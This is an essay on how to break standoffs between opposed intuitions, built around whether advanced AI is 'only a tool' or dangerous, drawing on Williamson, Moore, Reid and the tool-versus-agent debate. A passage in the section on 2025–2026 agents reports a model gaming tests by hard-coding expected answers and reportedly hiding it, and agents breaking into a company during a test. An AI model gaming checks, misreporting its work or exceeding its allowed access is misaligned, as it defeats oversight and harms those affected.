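# How to decide between opposed intuitions when each side can reject the other's argument

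## Two arguments that each refute the other

Philosophers say that one person's modus ponens is another person's modus tollens. The saying describes a common kind of deadlock, in which two people accept the same statement of the form "if P then Q" but validly draw opposite conclusions from it. One believes P and infers Q (modus ponens), while the other rejects Q and infers that P is false (modus tollens).

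Such deadlocks occur in arguments about God, knowledge, what people owe to strangers and animals, and now artificial intelligence (AI). In the AI dispute, each side tends to start from an intuition, which here means a claim that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from an argument. More argument of the usual kind does not break the deadlock. Epistemologists, moral philosophers and psychologists have proposed other ways to choose between opposed intuitions, such as checking whether an intuition survives a change of wording or asking what causes people to have it.

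### One conditional and two conclusions

Suppose Anna and Ben agree that if the corner shop is open, its lights are on. Anna has just looked up the opening hours. She reasons that the shop is open, so its lights are on. Ben is across the street, looking at the shop's dark windows. He reasons that the lights are off, so the shop is closed. Anna has used modus ponens: from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q. Ben has used modus tollens: from "if P then Q" and not-Q, infer not-P. Both inferences are valid, but each conclusion contradicts the other person's premise, so at least one of them started from something false. Ben can check whether the shop is open by crossing the road and trying the door.

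The AI dispute starts from two opposed intuitions. The tool intuition is that AI is software, and software is a tool that does only what people make it or tell it to do. The danger intuition is that building AI agents that outmatch humans is dangerous in itself unless people have secured control over them. An agent here is a system that pursues goals by taking actions, often many in a row. People with either intuition can accept that if AI is only a tool, it poses no danger of its own, though people could still use it to do harm, as a burglar might use a crowbar.

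The tool side argues by modus ponens:

1. If AI is only a tool, it poses no danger of its own.
2. AI is only a tool.
3. So AI poses no danger of its own.

The danger side argues by modus tollens:

1. If AI is only a tool, it poses no danger of its own.
2. AI that outmatches us does pose a danger of its own.
3. So AI of that kind is not only a tool.

Both arguments share line 1, the conditional. Each side's conclusion contradicts the other side's line 2, so anyone who accepts one argument has a valid reason to reject the other. A standoff is a dispute in which both sides accept the same conditional and each uses its own intuition to reject the other's.

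### Who holds the two intuitions

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the beliefs of 111 AI experts fell into two clusters, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The best-known people near each pole hold more detailed views than these labels suggest.

On the danger side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their claim is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, built with roughly today's methods and understanding. It leaves open the possibility of a safe system built on a much better science. They argue for the danger at length, so it is hardly a bare intuition for them, though many of their readers are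 probably drawn to the conclusion before they have followed the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail because the systems would be much smarter than the people trying to contain them. But he also suggested building in something like a mother's concern for her child. He therefore thinks people might live safely alongside machines they do not dominate, and "control" in the danger intuition needs a slightly broader meaning to cover that hope.

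On the tool side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, which they mean partly as a description of present systems, partly as a forecast, and partly as advice about how to treat the technology. They also expect accidents and misuse that call for real work on safeguards. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is even further from saying that AI is just a tool. Replying to Hinton in August 2025, he proposed AI systems whose design permits only actions that serve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. LeCun's confidence in these systems rests on the guardrails, since a system that plans how to reach its objectives is already more than a simple tool.

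The investor Marc Andreessen gives a plainer version of the tool intuition in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he writes that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Both this version and its opposite are common among people who have never read any of these authors.

### Why logical form cannot choose

Neither argument has priority because of its form. Modus ponens runs forwards from a premise to what follows, while modus tollens can seem like a refusal to follow. Williamson (2022) shows in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens* that this apparent difference is an accident of phrasing. Any statement "if P then Q" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not-Q then not-P", because both exclude only the possibility that P is true and Q is false. The shared conditional can therefore be rewritten as "if AI poses a danger of its own, it is not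 only a tool". With this version in line 1, the danger side uses modus ponens and the tool side uses modus tollens, although the conditional makes the same claim about AI.

Williamson's example comes from Hilary Putnam and W. V. Quine. One can define reference so that "rabbit" picks out rabbits. One can also define it so that "rabbit" picks out, for each rabbit, everything in the universe except that rabbit, and adjust the rest of the language so that every true sentence stays true and the same observations would support each sentence. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which definition is correct, a thesis known as ontological relativity. Putnam used a similar argument to reject metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world has a fixed structure independent of how anyone describes it. He held that metaphysical realism leaves no intelligible way to avoid Quine's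 thesis, which he found unacceptable. On Williamson's reconstruction, the two men agree that realism leads to relativity, but the logic of that step doesn't show whether to accept relativity or reject realism.

The conditional that both sides accept about AI also leaves more open than the two slogans suggest. It rules out only that AI is both a mere tool and dangerous of its own accord. AI could still be a harmless tool, a dangerous non-tool, or a harmless non-tool, and LeCun's position is closest to the last of these. So someone who gives up the intuition that AI is only a tool need not accept that it is dangerous.

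Softening the claims into probabilities does not break the deadlock either. Suppose a person is certain of the shared conditional and gives "AI is only a tool" a probability of 0.9. The conditional excludes a dangerous tool, so all of that 0.9 must fall on "a harmless tool", and the probability of no danger comes out at 0.9 or more. Now start from the other end. A person who gives danger a probability of 0.9 must, by the same reasoning, give at least 0.9 to AI's being more than a tool. Taken alone, the conditional imposes a single constraint on anybody's opinions:

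P(AI is only a tool) ≤ P(AI poses no danger of its own)

Someone who puts these at 0.9 and 0.95 satisfies it. So does someone who puts them at 0.05 and 0.1.

Williamson does find one difference between the two directions. Suppose the conditional means only that, given that AI is a tool, the probability of no danger is 0.9. Someone certain that AI is a tool then concludes that the probability of no danger is 0.9, while someone certain of the danger concludes that the probability that AI is a tool is zero, which is a stronger result. But that result depends on certainty about the danger, which is what's in dispute, and the difference mostly disappears with less certainty. If the probability of danger is 0.9, the probability that AI is a tool can be anything up to about 0.11.

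Not every argument can be rejected this way. Williamson points to mathematics, where a proof of the premise makes denying the conclusion hopeless. Even there, the derivation alone doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject an assumption. The online essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes two cases from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Suppose first that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a fraction as a solution. Then x² − 2 = 0 has a solution p/q, so p² = 2q². The highest power of 2 that divides p² has an even exponent, and the highest power of 2 that divides 2q² has an odd one. Since p² and 2q² are equal, the same exponent must be both even and odd, so mathematicians reject the assumption. Now suppose that every polynomial equation has some kind of solution. Then x² + 1 = 0 has a solution, i, which cannot be positive, negative or zero, because its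 square is −1. In this case mathematicians kept the assumption and accepted i as a new kind of number. An integer that is both even and odd contradicts settled facts about integers, whereas i contradicted only an expectation about what numbers are like, and it turned out to be extremely useful.

### Why intuition, evidence and truth do not help

Williamson thinks that asking which side's second line is more intuitive usually fails to settle the dispute, because a person can reasonably deny having the other person's intuition. He cites Frank Ramsey's reply to John Maynard Keynes, who held that people can perceive relations of probability between statements. Ramsey answered that he perceived no such relations and suspected others didn't either, because they agreed so little about which ones held.

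People who find the other side's premise plausible can also end up rejecting it. If the premise, together with a conditional that everyone accepts, leads to a conclusion they have good reason to reject, they can decide that the premise was never as modest as it sounded. Williamson calls such a premise a wolf in sheep's clothing. "Software is a tool" sounds modest, but with the shared conditional it implies that no AI, however capable, could be dangerous of its own accord. Those who hold that software is a tool can make the same objection to "things that outmatch us are dangerous", which sounds like ordinary prudence but, with the same conditional, implies that some software has stopped being a tool.

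Calling the disputed premise "evidence" changes little, because on the usual philosophical accounts a claim is part of someone's evidence only if that person knows, believes or grants it, and the other side does none of these. Facts that both sides already accept about how AI systems behave can still serve as evidence, and Williamson's argument gives no reason to ignore them. Appealing to truth doesn't help either. At most one of the arguments is sound, because if the tool side's two premises are true, the danger side's conclusion is false, and vice versa. But nobody can use that fact to find out which, if either, is sound without first settling the question at issue.

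### The Moorean shift

Both sides are making a move with a respectable history, named after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In lectures of 1910–11, Moore considered principles of David Hume's that seemed to imply he could not know that the pencil he was holding existed. Moore replied that he did know it, so the principles must contain a mistake. In 1939 he offered a famous proof of an external world by holding up his hands. Later writers often put the lesson in terms of a modern sceptic, who says that if I do not know I am not a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying my experiences, then I do not know that this is my hand. The sceptic adds that I do not know I am not such a brain. The common-sense reply accepts the conditional, insists that I do know this is my hand, and infers that I know I am not a brain in a vat. Williamson notes that Thomas Baldwin disputes the attribution of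 this reply to Moore.

A Moorean shift answers a valid argument by denying its conclusion and inferring that a premise is false. The philosopher William Rowe named it "the G. E. Moore shift" in *The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism* (1979). Rowe argued that some intense suffering serves no greater good, that an all-powerful and wholly good being would have prevented such suffering, and therefore that no such being exists. He thought a believer should not respond by looking for the hidden good in each case of suffering. It would be better to accept the second premise, start from the belief that God exists, and conclude that the suffering must serve some greater good.

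Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when a person may refuse to give way to an argument in which they can find no flaw, and when refusing is dogmatism. He takes up a phrase from David Lewis (1996), who in *Elusive Knowledge* calls it a Moorean fact that we know a lot, and explains that a Moorean fact is something "we know better than we know the premises" of any philosophical argument against it. On this picture, the shift rests on comparing how sure we are of each claim. Moore is surer that he has hands than he is of any abstract principle about knowledge, so when the two conflict he gives up the principle.

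Nearly everybody finds "here is a hand" much more plausible than the sceptic's principle. Even the sceptic reaches for a cup without first proving that it is there. So a bystander with no training in philosophy already holds the belief on which the reply depends. The reply also benefits from resting on a judgement about a particular case, whereas the sceptic relies on a general principle. Kelly defends giving up the general principle when the two conflict.

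Some philosophers disagree even in this favourable setting. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against both Kelly's preference for particular judgements and the idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails. The philosopher William Lycan presents the sceptic's complaint that if common-sense beliefs are innocent until proven guilty, the sceptical hypothesis should get the same presumption.

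The AI case lacks the features that help Moore. A programmer who has spent twenty years watching software follow its code may be surer that software is a tool than of any story about superintelligence. Someone who keeps thinking about what happened to other species when humans became cleverer than them may be surer of the danger than of any definition of software. Both have compared their beliefs honestly and reached opposite results, and they and the bystander share no belief comparable to the belief in hands. Kelly's preference for particular cases doesn't help, because both intuitions are generalisations that reach beyond the systems people have observed so far. The complaint about unequal treatment also applies here. One side presumes that a program is a tool until someone shows otherwise, the other presumes that a powerful new agent is dangerous until someone shows that it is safe, and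 each considers its own presumption the natural one.

*One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes a distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that explains why these exchanges become repetitive. Countering an argument means arguing for the opposite conclusion, while invalidating it means showing that one of its steps fails or one of its premises is false. The two AI arguments counter each other completely. Each also implies that the other has a false premise, but only by relying on the intuition that the other side rejects, so neither side learns where it went wrong and both tend to repeat their argument more firmly. The essay warns that a shift used in this way can become a licence for fanaticism, since a person willing to deny enough conclusions need never change their mind.

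### Three different questions

People who argue about a standoff often run together questions that have separate answers:

- Which side is right? This is a question about AI, and how anyone feels about it makes no difference to the answer.
- What may each side reasonably believe, given its own experience and evidence?
- What should persuade a third person who has no view yet?

In a passage that *One Man's Modus Ponens* reproduces, Thomas Nagel describes Alvin Plantinga's example of a defendant in a criminal trial. The evidence against her is very convincing, but she remembers not having committed the crime. She may reasonably go on believing that she is innocent, and the jurors, who do not have her memory, may reasonably convict her. Whether she did it is a separate question. Rowe made a similar distinction in his 1979 paper. He thought that God does not exist, but that some believers are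 rational to think otherwise, a position he called friendly atheism.

A long career in software, or long study of how trained systems go wrong, can therefore entitle a person to a firm opinion about AI without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it. Some philosophers would accept this, because they see philosophy as a personal matter of fitting one's beliefs to all the arguments, evidence and intuitions one has. Williamson replies that this view concedes the problem, because it allows people with different intuitions to hold opposite views for ever and gives newcomers no guidance until they have mastered the whole literature.

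He describes the difficulty from a newcomer's point of view. She wants to know whether AI poses a danger of its own. She reads the argument that it does not, then the argument that it does, and sees that each is a reasonable answer to the other. A legislator voting on an AI bill, a voter, and a student choosing what to work on are all in this position. Hearing either intuition again from a more distinguished speaker will not help her much. She needs a tie-breaker, a test that she can apply in the same way to both intuitions and that gives her a reason to trust one more than the other.

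## Writing the dispute down and checking that it is a tie

A tie-breaker is useful only if there is a tie, and many apparent standoffs turn out to be something else. If Anna had looked up the shop's hours for Monday and Ben was looking at its dark windows on Sunday, both could be right, and they would have nothing to decide. Arguments about AI often go wrong in the same way, though it is harder to notice while each side repeats a slogan. Four steps help:

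1. Write each claim as a full sentence.
2. Say which systems the sentence is about, and when.
3. State the conditional in words that both sides accept.
4. Ask each side how confident it is in every line, including the conditional.

A programmer who says "AI is just a tool" may mean that the systems on sale today do only what people make them or tell them to do. Someone who says "AI is dangerous" may mean that agents that are better than people at nearly every mental task will be dangerous if companies build them in the next twenty years without securing control over them. A person can consistently believe both. The shared conditional gives no reason to drop either claim, because it only links claims about the same systems at the same time.

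### Fixing the date

Two groups with opposed views tried something like this in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. At a workshop that July, people from both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

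The joint statement that followed in November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, divides the question into before and after "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It uses the term for systems that can do virtually everything people can do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to function mostly as a tool before that point. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, both expect the results to be anything but normal.

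Much of what looked like a clash of intuitions was therefore a disagreement about dates. In the joint statement, the three *AI 2027* forecasters give 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median years for strong AGI. AI Futures, replying from the *AI 2027* side in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs at which people outperform the best AI. Evidence about the pace of progress bears directly on this disagreement, and both sides can examine it without first deciding whose intuition to trust.

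One disagreement remains even when both sides talk about the same date. Both agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think means of control other than alignment will help manage the risk. Kokotajlo's group accepts this for weaker systems but expects those means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This disagreement is narrower than "tool" against "danger" and much closer to a real standoff.

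### What "tool", "agent" and "dangerous" can mean

Agreeing on a date does not help if the two sides use the same word to mean different things. "Tool" has at least three meanings in this dispute, and the strength of the tool side's argument depends on which one is used.

| "Tool" means something that | Does such a thing pose no danger of its own? | Is AI that outmatches people a tool in this sense? |
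|---|---|---|
| people make for a use | Not always: a boiler can burst while its owner uses it properly | Yes, if someone builds it for a purpose |
| has no goals of its own | Not always: it can still cause accidents | Disputed, and it depends on what counts as a goal |
| stays under people's control | Yes, almost by definition | This is what the two sides disagree about |

The argument can sound stronger than it is if "tool" changes meaning from one premise to the next. No single meaning makes both premises obvious. "AI is only a tool" is most convincing if a tool is something people make for a use, but "A tool poses no danger of its own" is most convincing if a tool is something people stay in control of.

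The danger side can make a similar mistake. A system that could cause a serious accident poses a danger of its own. Together with the conditional about control, this implies that people do not fully control the system, but not that the system has goals, let alone that it would turn against anyone.

The word "agent" is no clearer. The forum question *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* asks people to explain the difference without using either word. The questioner suggests that an agent has its own goals while a tool has goals that someone else set. But a programmer can order a tool to reach a goal, or program an agent with the same goal, and the questioner cannot say what would differ inside the machine. Other people call a system an agent if it acts without asking for approval, whoever chose the goal. *AGI isn't just a technology* treats agency as a matter of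 degree. A chess program has a little, since it picks moves to play well, while a person who makes long plans with many smaller goals has much more. Bruiger (2018) traces the confusion to borrowing words such as "goal" and "agent" from conscious human experience, which makes it harder to find the threshold between a mechanical tool and an autonomous agent, if there is one.

As for "dangerous", *AGI isn't just a technology* distinguishes a system that decides to kill someone and plans how to do it from one that kills by accident or misuse. The shared conditional excludes misuse, because a burglar's crowbar isn't itself dangerous, but it leaves open whether accidents count. The danger intuition also includes the condition "unless people have secured control". Someone who answers "but of course people will stay in control" is therefore disagreeing about how hard control will be, not about whether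 uncontrolled agents would be dangerous.

Sometimes it is enough to replace a vague word with a precise one made for the purpose, a method philosophers call explication. It's often quicker to ban the word and ask each side what it expects to happen.

### The tool-versus-agent exchange

An exchange that began in 2012 shows how much a dispute can change once people write it down. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He objected, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents.

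Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many routes for things like distance and traffic and displays the best. If the user dislikes the route, she changes the settings or ignores it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) turned this into a definition. Both a tool and an agent can calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the program's data. The tool then explains this calculation to the user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky wrote that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can choose which kind of program to build. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

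Karnofsky shared the intuition that agents were dangerous. He thought that if the institute built a superintelligent agent and switched it on after a hundred brilliant experts had checked the argument that its goals were friendly, the chance of a disastrous outcome would be above 90%. His version of the tool intuition was about a different kind of program, and he disagreed with the institute over which kind people could and should build.

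The replies disputed several claims. The forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* summarises Yudkowsky's answer as being that tool AI was not trivial to build and not obviously how AGI should or would be developed. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reprint of the argument, pointed out that people already used simple agents, such as scripts that check servers and send a warning, or a robot that cleans the living room.

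Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gave the fullest case that people would not stop at tools. Gwern argued that agents would be faster. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace, and a rival who removes the reviewer can go much faster. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run learns more than one that takes its data as given. An agent can also choose only to give advice, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

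Those arguments are about what people will build. Gwern made a separate point about whether tools are safe, which bears on the conditional. A reviewer can miss a dangerous suggestion, a summary can leave out the drawback that matters most, and people check less as they come to trust the system. Even Google Maps affects the world, because thousands of drivers follow its directions and can make traffic in an area worse.

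*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most developed alternative to the picture of AI as a single powerful agent. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, including the service of developing new services. For example, a translation system could use superhuman knowledge of history, physics and psychology to translate a text without making any plans about the world. Agents would be one class of product among others. Drexler saw little incentive to build risky agents that keep redesigning themselves, because services could do everything useful that such agents would. He and Gwern therefore disagreed about incentives, which is an empirical matter.

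Drexler warned that AI services could help bad actors, support addictive applications and make it easier to develop dangerous agents. He also wanted more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services. Neither he nor Gwern would accept "if AI is only a tool, it poses no danger of its own" without qualification, and Karnofsky accepted something like it only on a narrow definition of "tool".

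In 2023, people in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* still disagreed about who had won. One thought AI was plainly heading towards agents. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because current systems could do far more kinds of work than the tool side would have predicted but showed much less agency than the agent side expected. A third thought the distinction was confused, since a plan good enough to steer the world is dangerous whether a machine or a person carries it out. The commenter who expected agents made the most useful contribution by saying what would prove him wrong. He would count himself as very wrong if the best systems in five more years were still basically autocomplete and nobody had coordinated to keep them that way.

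### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 change

Companies now sell agents, which settles part of the exchange. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. It also cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, but cautioned that its tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond that length.

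By Karnofsky's definition, a program is not a tool if it edits files or buys things without first showing someone its plan. Many current products do more than give advice for people to carry out, so Karnofsky's default picture has held up badly, though he may still be right that tools are safer than agents. Drexler's account has held up better because the services he described include an agent that completes a limited task for a customer and then stops, even if it takes many actions along the way.

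The tool intuition, that software "does only what people make it or tell it to do", needs more careful wording, because "make" can mean "cause" or "intend". Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a programming task with tests to pass, sometimes wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Users reported that it sometimes hid this. Nobody had asked the model to cheat, but the cheating came from training that people had designed. If "make" means "cause", people did make the model cheat, and the tool intuition is true of every program anyone could train, including a catastrophic one, so it is no reassurance that software is safe. If "make" means "intend", the intuition is false of this model, and of the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

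Cases like these show which version of the tool claim is worth arguing about, but not what will happen when agents outmatch people, because cheating on a programming test falls far short of escaping human control. It also helps when people say beforehand what would change their minds. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People can disagree about whether a product meets that standard, but they can at least try it.

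The two sides can now write down a disagreement that is about the same systems and uses words in the same sense:

- **Shared conditional:** If AI agents that outmatch people do only what people intend, they pose no danger of their own.
- **Tool side:** Agents of this kind, if companies build them with roughly today's methods, will do only what people intend.
- **Danger side:** Agents of this kind, if companies build them with roughly today's methods, will pose a danger of their own.

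### Working the probabilities

That leaves the question of confidence. Consider a legislator who feels the pull of both intuitions and has not yet noticed that they conflict. Let t be her confidence in the tool side's claim and d her confidence in the danger side's claim. Assume for now that the two are independent, which means that learning whether one claim is true would not change her confidence in the other. She then has four possibilities to consider:

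- both claims are true, with probability td
- only the tool claim is true, with probability t(1 − d)
- only the danger claim is true, with probability d(1 − t)
- neither is true, with probability (1 − t)(1 − d)

The shared conditional rules out "both". She removes that possibility and scales up the other three in proportion, so that they add up to 1 again. The odds of tool-only to danger-only are then

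t(1 − d) / d(1 − t) = [t/(1 − t)] / [d/(1 − d)]

If she began with 0.9 for each claim, "both" had a probability of 0.81, each claim alone had 0.09, and "neither" had 0.01. Removing "both" leaves a total of 0.19. The two claims are now exactly tied at 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47 each, and "neither" has about 0.05. She was nearly sure of each claim before, but now she should think each is slightly more likely to be false than true.

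The formula also quantifies the Moorean comparison of how sure a person is of each claim. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.9 give odds of 11 to 1 in favour of the surer claim, even though the two numbers look close. A person who is that much surer of one claim does not have a tie. But few people can tell whether their confidence is 0.99 or 0.95, and at 0.95 the odds are only about 2 to 1.

Now suppose she began with 0.8 for the tool claim and 0.7 for the danger claim. The middle column of the table shows the result if she is certain of the conditional.

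| Possibility | At first | Certain of the conditional | About 0.9 confident in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 0.56 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Only the tool claim true | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Only the danger claim true | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Neither true | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

She probably can't be certain of the conditional, because an agent could do exactly what its owners intend and still have effects that nobody foresaw. To allow roughly for this, she can keep a tenth of the weight on "both" (0.056) and scale all the weights up as before. The last column gives the result. Her total confidence is now about 0.60 in the tool claim and about 0.40 in the danger claim. Both figures are higher than when she was certain of the conditional, because each now includes the chance that both claims are true.

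The background assumptions need a number too. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives an example from Derek Parfit, who assumed, as some cosmologists do, that fewer than one in a billion billion possible starting conditions would have produced a universe capable of supporting life. He argued that even atheists should find it more probable that God chose those conditions than that they arose by chance. The critic William Flesch replied that a mistake by the cosmologists is vastly more probable than either. Parfit had compared two explanations while treating the assumption behind the comparison as certain. In the AI dispute, a person who finds both claims very hard to give up should consider whether the conditional is weaker than either claim.

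### What the numbers hide

The calculation depends on the assumption of independence, which is hard to defend. It implies that before the legislator noticed the conflict, she thought an agent that does only what people intend was exactly as likely to be dangerous as one that does not. She might instead have formed both opinions by trusting her first impressions of machines in general. If one turned out to be wrong, she would have less reason to trust the other.

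With confidences of 0.8 in the tool claim and 0.7 in the danger claim, she could have given "both" any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If she gave it 0.5, removing it leaves 0.6 for the tool claim, 0.4 for the danger claim and 0 for "neither". If she gave it 0.7, removing it leaves one third for the tool claim, 0 for the danger claim and two thirds for "neither". The claim that starts ahead stays ahead, because removing "both" takes the same amount from each. But the size of its lead and the likelihood of "neither" depend on the probability given to "both", which people are rarely asked for.

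Philosophers also disagree about how to change one's opinions on learning a conditional. The legislator could reason that she has learned that obedient agents are safe, but nothing about how likely agents are to be obedient. She then keeps the tool claim at 0.8. The danger claim can be true only in the remaining 0.2, and 0.7 of that is 0.14. Alternatively, she could reason from the contrapositive that she has learned that dangerous agents do not do only what people intend, but nothing about how likely agents are to be dangerous. She then keeps the danger claim at 0.7 and reduces the tool claim to 0.8 of the remaining 0.3, which is 0.24. The two versions of the conditional are equivalent, but each method keeps one side's starting probability and lowers the other's, so choosing between the methods raises the same problem as choosing between modus ponens and modus tollens.

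A standard rule for filling in missing probabilities does not break this tie. The rule, part of the objective Bayesian logic that Williamson discusses, spreads probability as evenly as the premises allow. Given the conditional and a probability of 0.9 for the tool claim, it divides the remaining 0.1 equally between danger and no danger, so the probability of no danger is 0.95. Given the conditional and 0.9 for the danger claim, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0.95 that the tool claim is false.

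The wording of the question about the conditional also matters. Somebody might give the tool claim a probability of 0.05 and the danger claim 0.9, and treat them as independent. She is then more than 95% confident that the claims are not both true, but only because she thinks the tool claim is very unlikely. If she supposes that agents do only what people intend, she still gives the danger claim 0.9, so she does not accept the conditional in any sense that could help the tool side. A better question is "If the tool claim turned out to be true, how confident would you be that such agents pose no danger of their own?"

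These calculations are therefore a way to check whether a dispute is close. If one side is well ahead under every reasonable assumption, the dispute is not a tie. If the lead depends on the assumption chosen, the person doing the calculations should treat the dispute as a tie and look for other reasons to trust one intuition more. Her numbers also measure only how confident she is, and she may be confident for bad reasons.

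### A checklist

The following questions distinguish a real tie from a verbal dispute, where the two sides disagree only about words, and from a dispute that one side has already lost.

1. Are both claims about the same systems at the same time? If one is about the programs of 2026 and the other about future superintelligence, both may be true.
2. Can each side state its claim without "tool", "agent" or "dangerous"? If they then expect the same things to happen, the dispute is verbal. Two people who agree on how an AI system will behave and still argue over whether to call it a tool are having a verbal dispute.
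3. Do both sides accept the conditional in its new wording, when they suppose its first half to be true? If not, they should argue about the conditional first. A person who means only that people make AI for a use loses here, because things that people make for a use can be dangerous of their own accord.
4. Does anything both sides can check already show that one of the claims is false? If so, the side that makes it has lost that version of the dispute. "AI only gives advice" fails this test.
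5. Does either claim stay well ahead when the starting confidences, the independence assumption and the confidence in the conditional change a little? If so, the person weighing them has no tie to break.

If neither side is clearly ahead after all five questions, the dispute is a real tie. One example is whether agents that outmatch people will do only what people intend, for anyone who finds both answers about equally convincing.

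## What a fair tie-breaker has to do

People in a standoff tend to propose tie-breakers that favour their own side. A programmer may want to trust whoever has written the most software. Someone who worries about superintelligence may want to trust whoever has thought about it longest. A newcomer has no reason to accept either proposal until she knows what a tie-breaker has to do. There are four requirements:

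1. It applies to both intuitions in the same way.
2. Someone on neither side can check the result.
3. Passing it has some connection with truth.
4. The two intuitions can score differently on it.

One way to check that a test applies to both sides is to write it with a blank where the intuition goes. "Has anyone proved that AI will escape control?" requires proof from one side only. Rewritten as "Has anyone proved that ___?", the test applies to both intuitions, and both fail it. A test with a blank can still be unfair. "Do most programmers believe that ___?" has one, but choosing programmers as the judges assumes that AI is like other software. It is safer to choose a test because it works in other disputes, before anyone knows which side it will favour here.

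The need for an outside check rules out strength of feeling as a tie-breaker, since nobody can compare the strength of Anna's feeling with that of Ben's. It also rules out "the true intuition wins". That rule would never favor a false intuition, but nobody can apply it without first settling the dispute.

A fair tie-breaker needs some connection with truth. A coin toss treats both sides alike, anyone can watch it, and only one side can win, but the result has nothing to do with AI. A fairly weak connection can still be useful. Suppose that exactly one of the two intuitions is true, that each seems equally likely, and that a test passes 60% of true intuitions and 40% of false ones. Suppose also that the two test results are independent, given which intuition is true. The tool intuition passes and the danger intuition fails. The probability of this result is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the tool intuition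 is true, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the danger intuition is true. The odds are now 9 to 4 for the tool intuition, a probability of about 0.69. Nobody has measured such rates for intuitions about AI, so real results will be much less exact.

Finally, consistency with the shared conditional is a sensible requirement for any intuition, but it cannot break the tie, because each intuition on its own meets it. Even a test that could separate the two may leave them tied by giving both the same score.

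Four tests meet these requirements well enough to be worth trying. The reframing test checks whether people keep an intuition when someone describes the same facts differently. The reflection test checks whether they keep it after calm, informed thought about the reasons against it. The independence test checks whether they would have it even if they didn't already accept the theory in dispute. The explanation test checks whether the best explanation of why they have it gives any reason to think it is true.

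### Earlier lists of criteria

Philosophers drew up such lists long before anyone argued about AI. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave one in 1785, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*. His subject was first principles, claims people believe as soon as they understand them and from which all other reasoning starts. He complained that when one person asserts a first principle and another denies it, both usually appeal to common sense and the discussion ends there.

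Reid was in a standoff with David Hume. Many philosophers of their time held that people are directly aware only of ideas in their own minds. Both men thought that if this theory is true, nobody knows anything about a world outside the mind. By Reid's account, Hume accepted the theory and concluded that nobody has such knowledge. Reid rejected the theory because he was sure that people do.

Reid held that nobody can prove a first principle directly, but he described five ways to support or discredit one:

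- Show that a person who rejects it accepts another principle with the same support. Sceptics trust their own consciousness but not their senses or memory, although all of these are natural faculties.
- Work out what follows from denying it, and see whether any of that is absurd.
- See whether people of different periods, nations and levels of education agree on it.
- See whether people believe it too early in life to have got it from teaching or bad reasoning. Reid's example is the belief that the people around us are alive and can think.
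- See whether anyone could manage everyday life without it.

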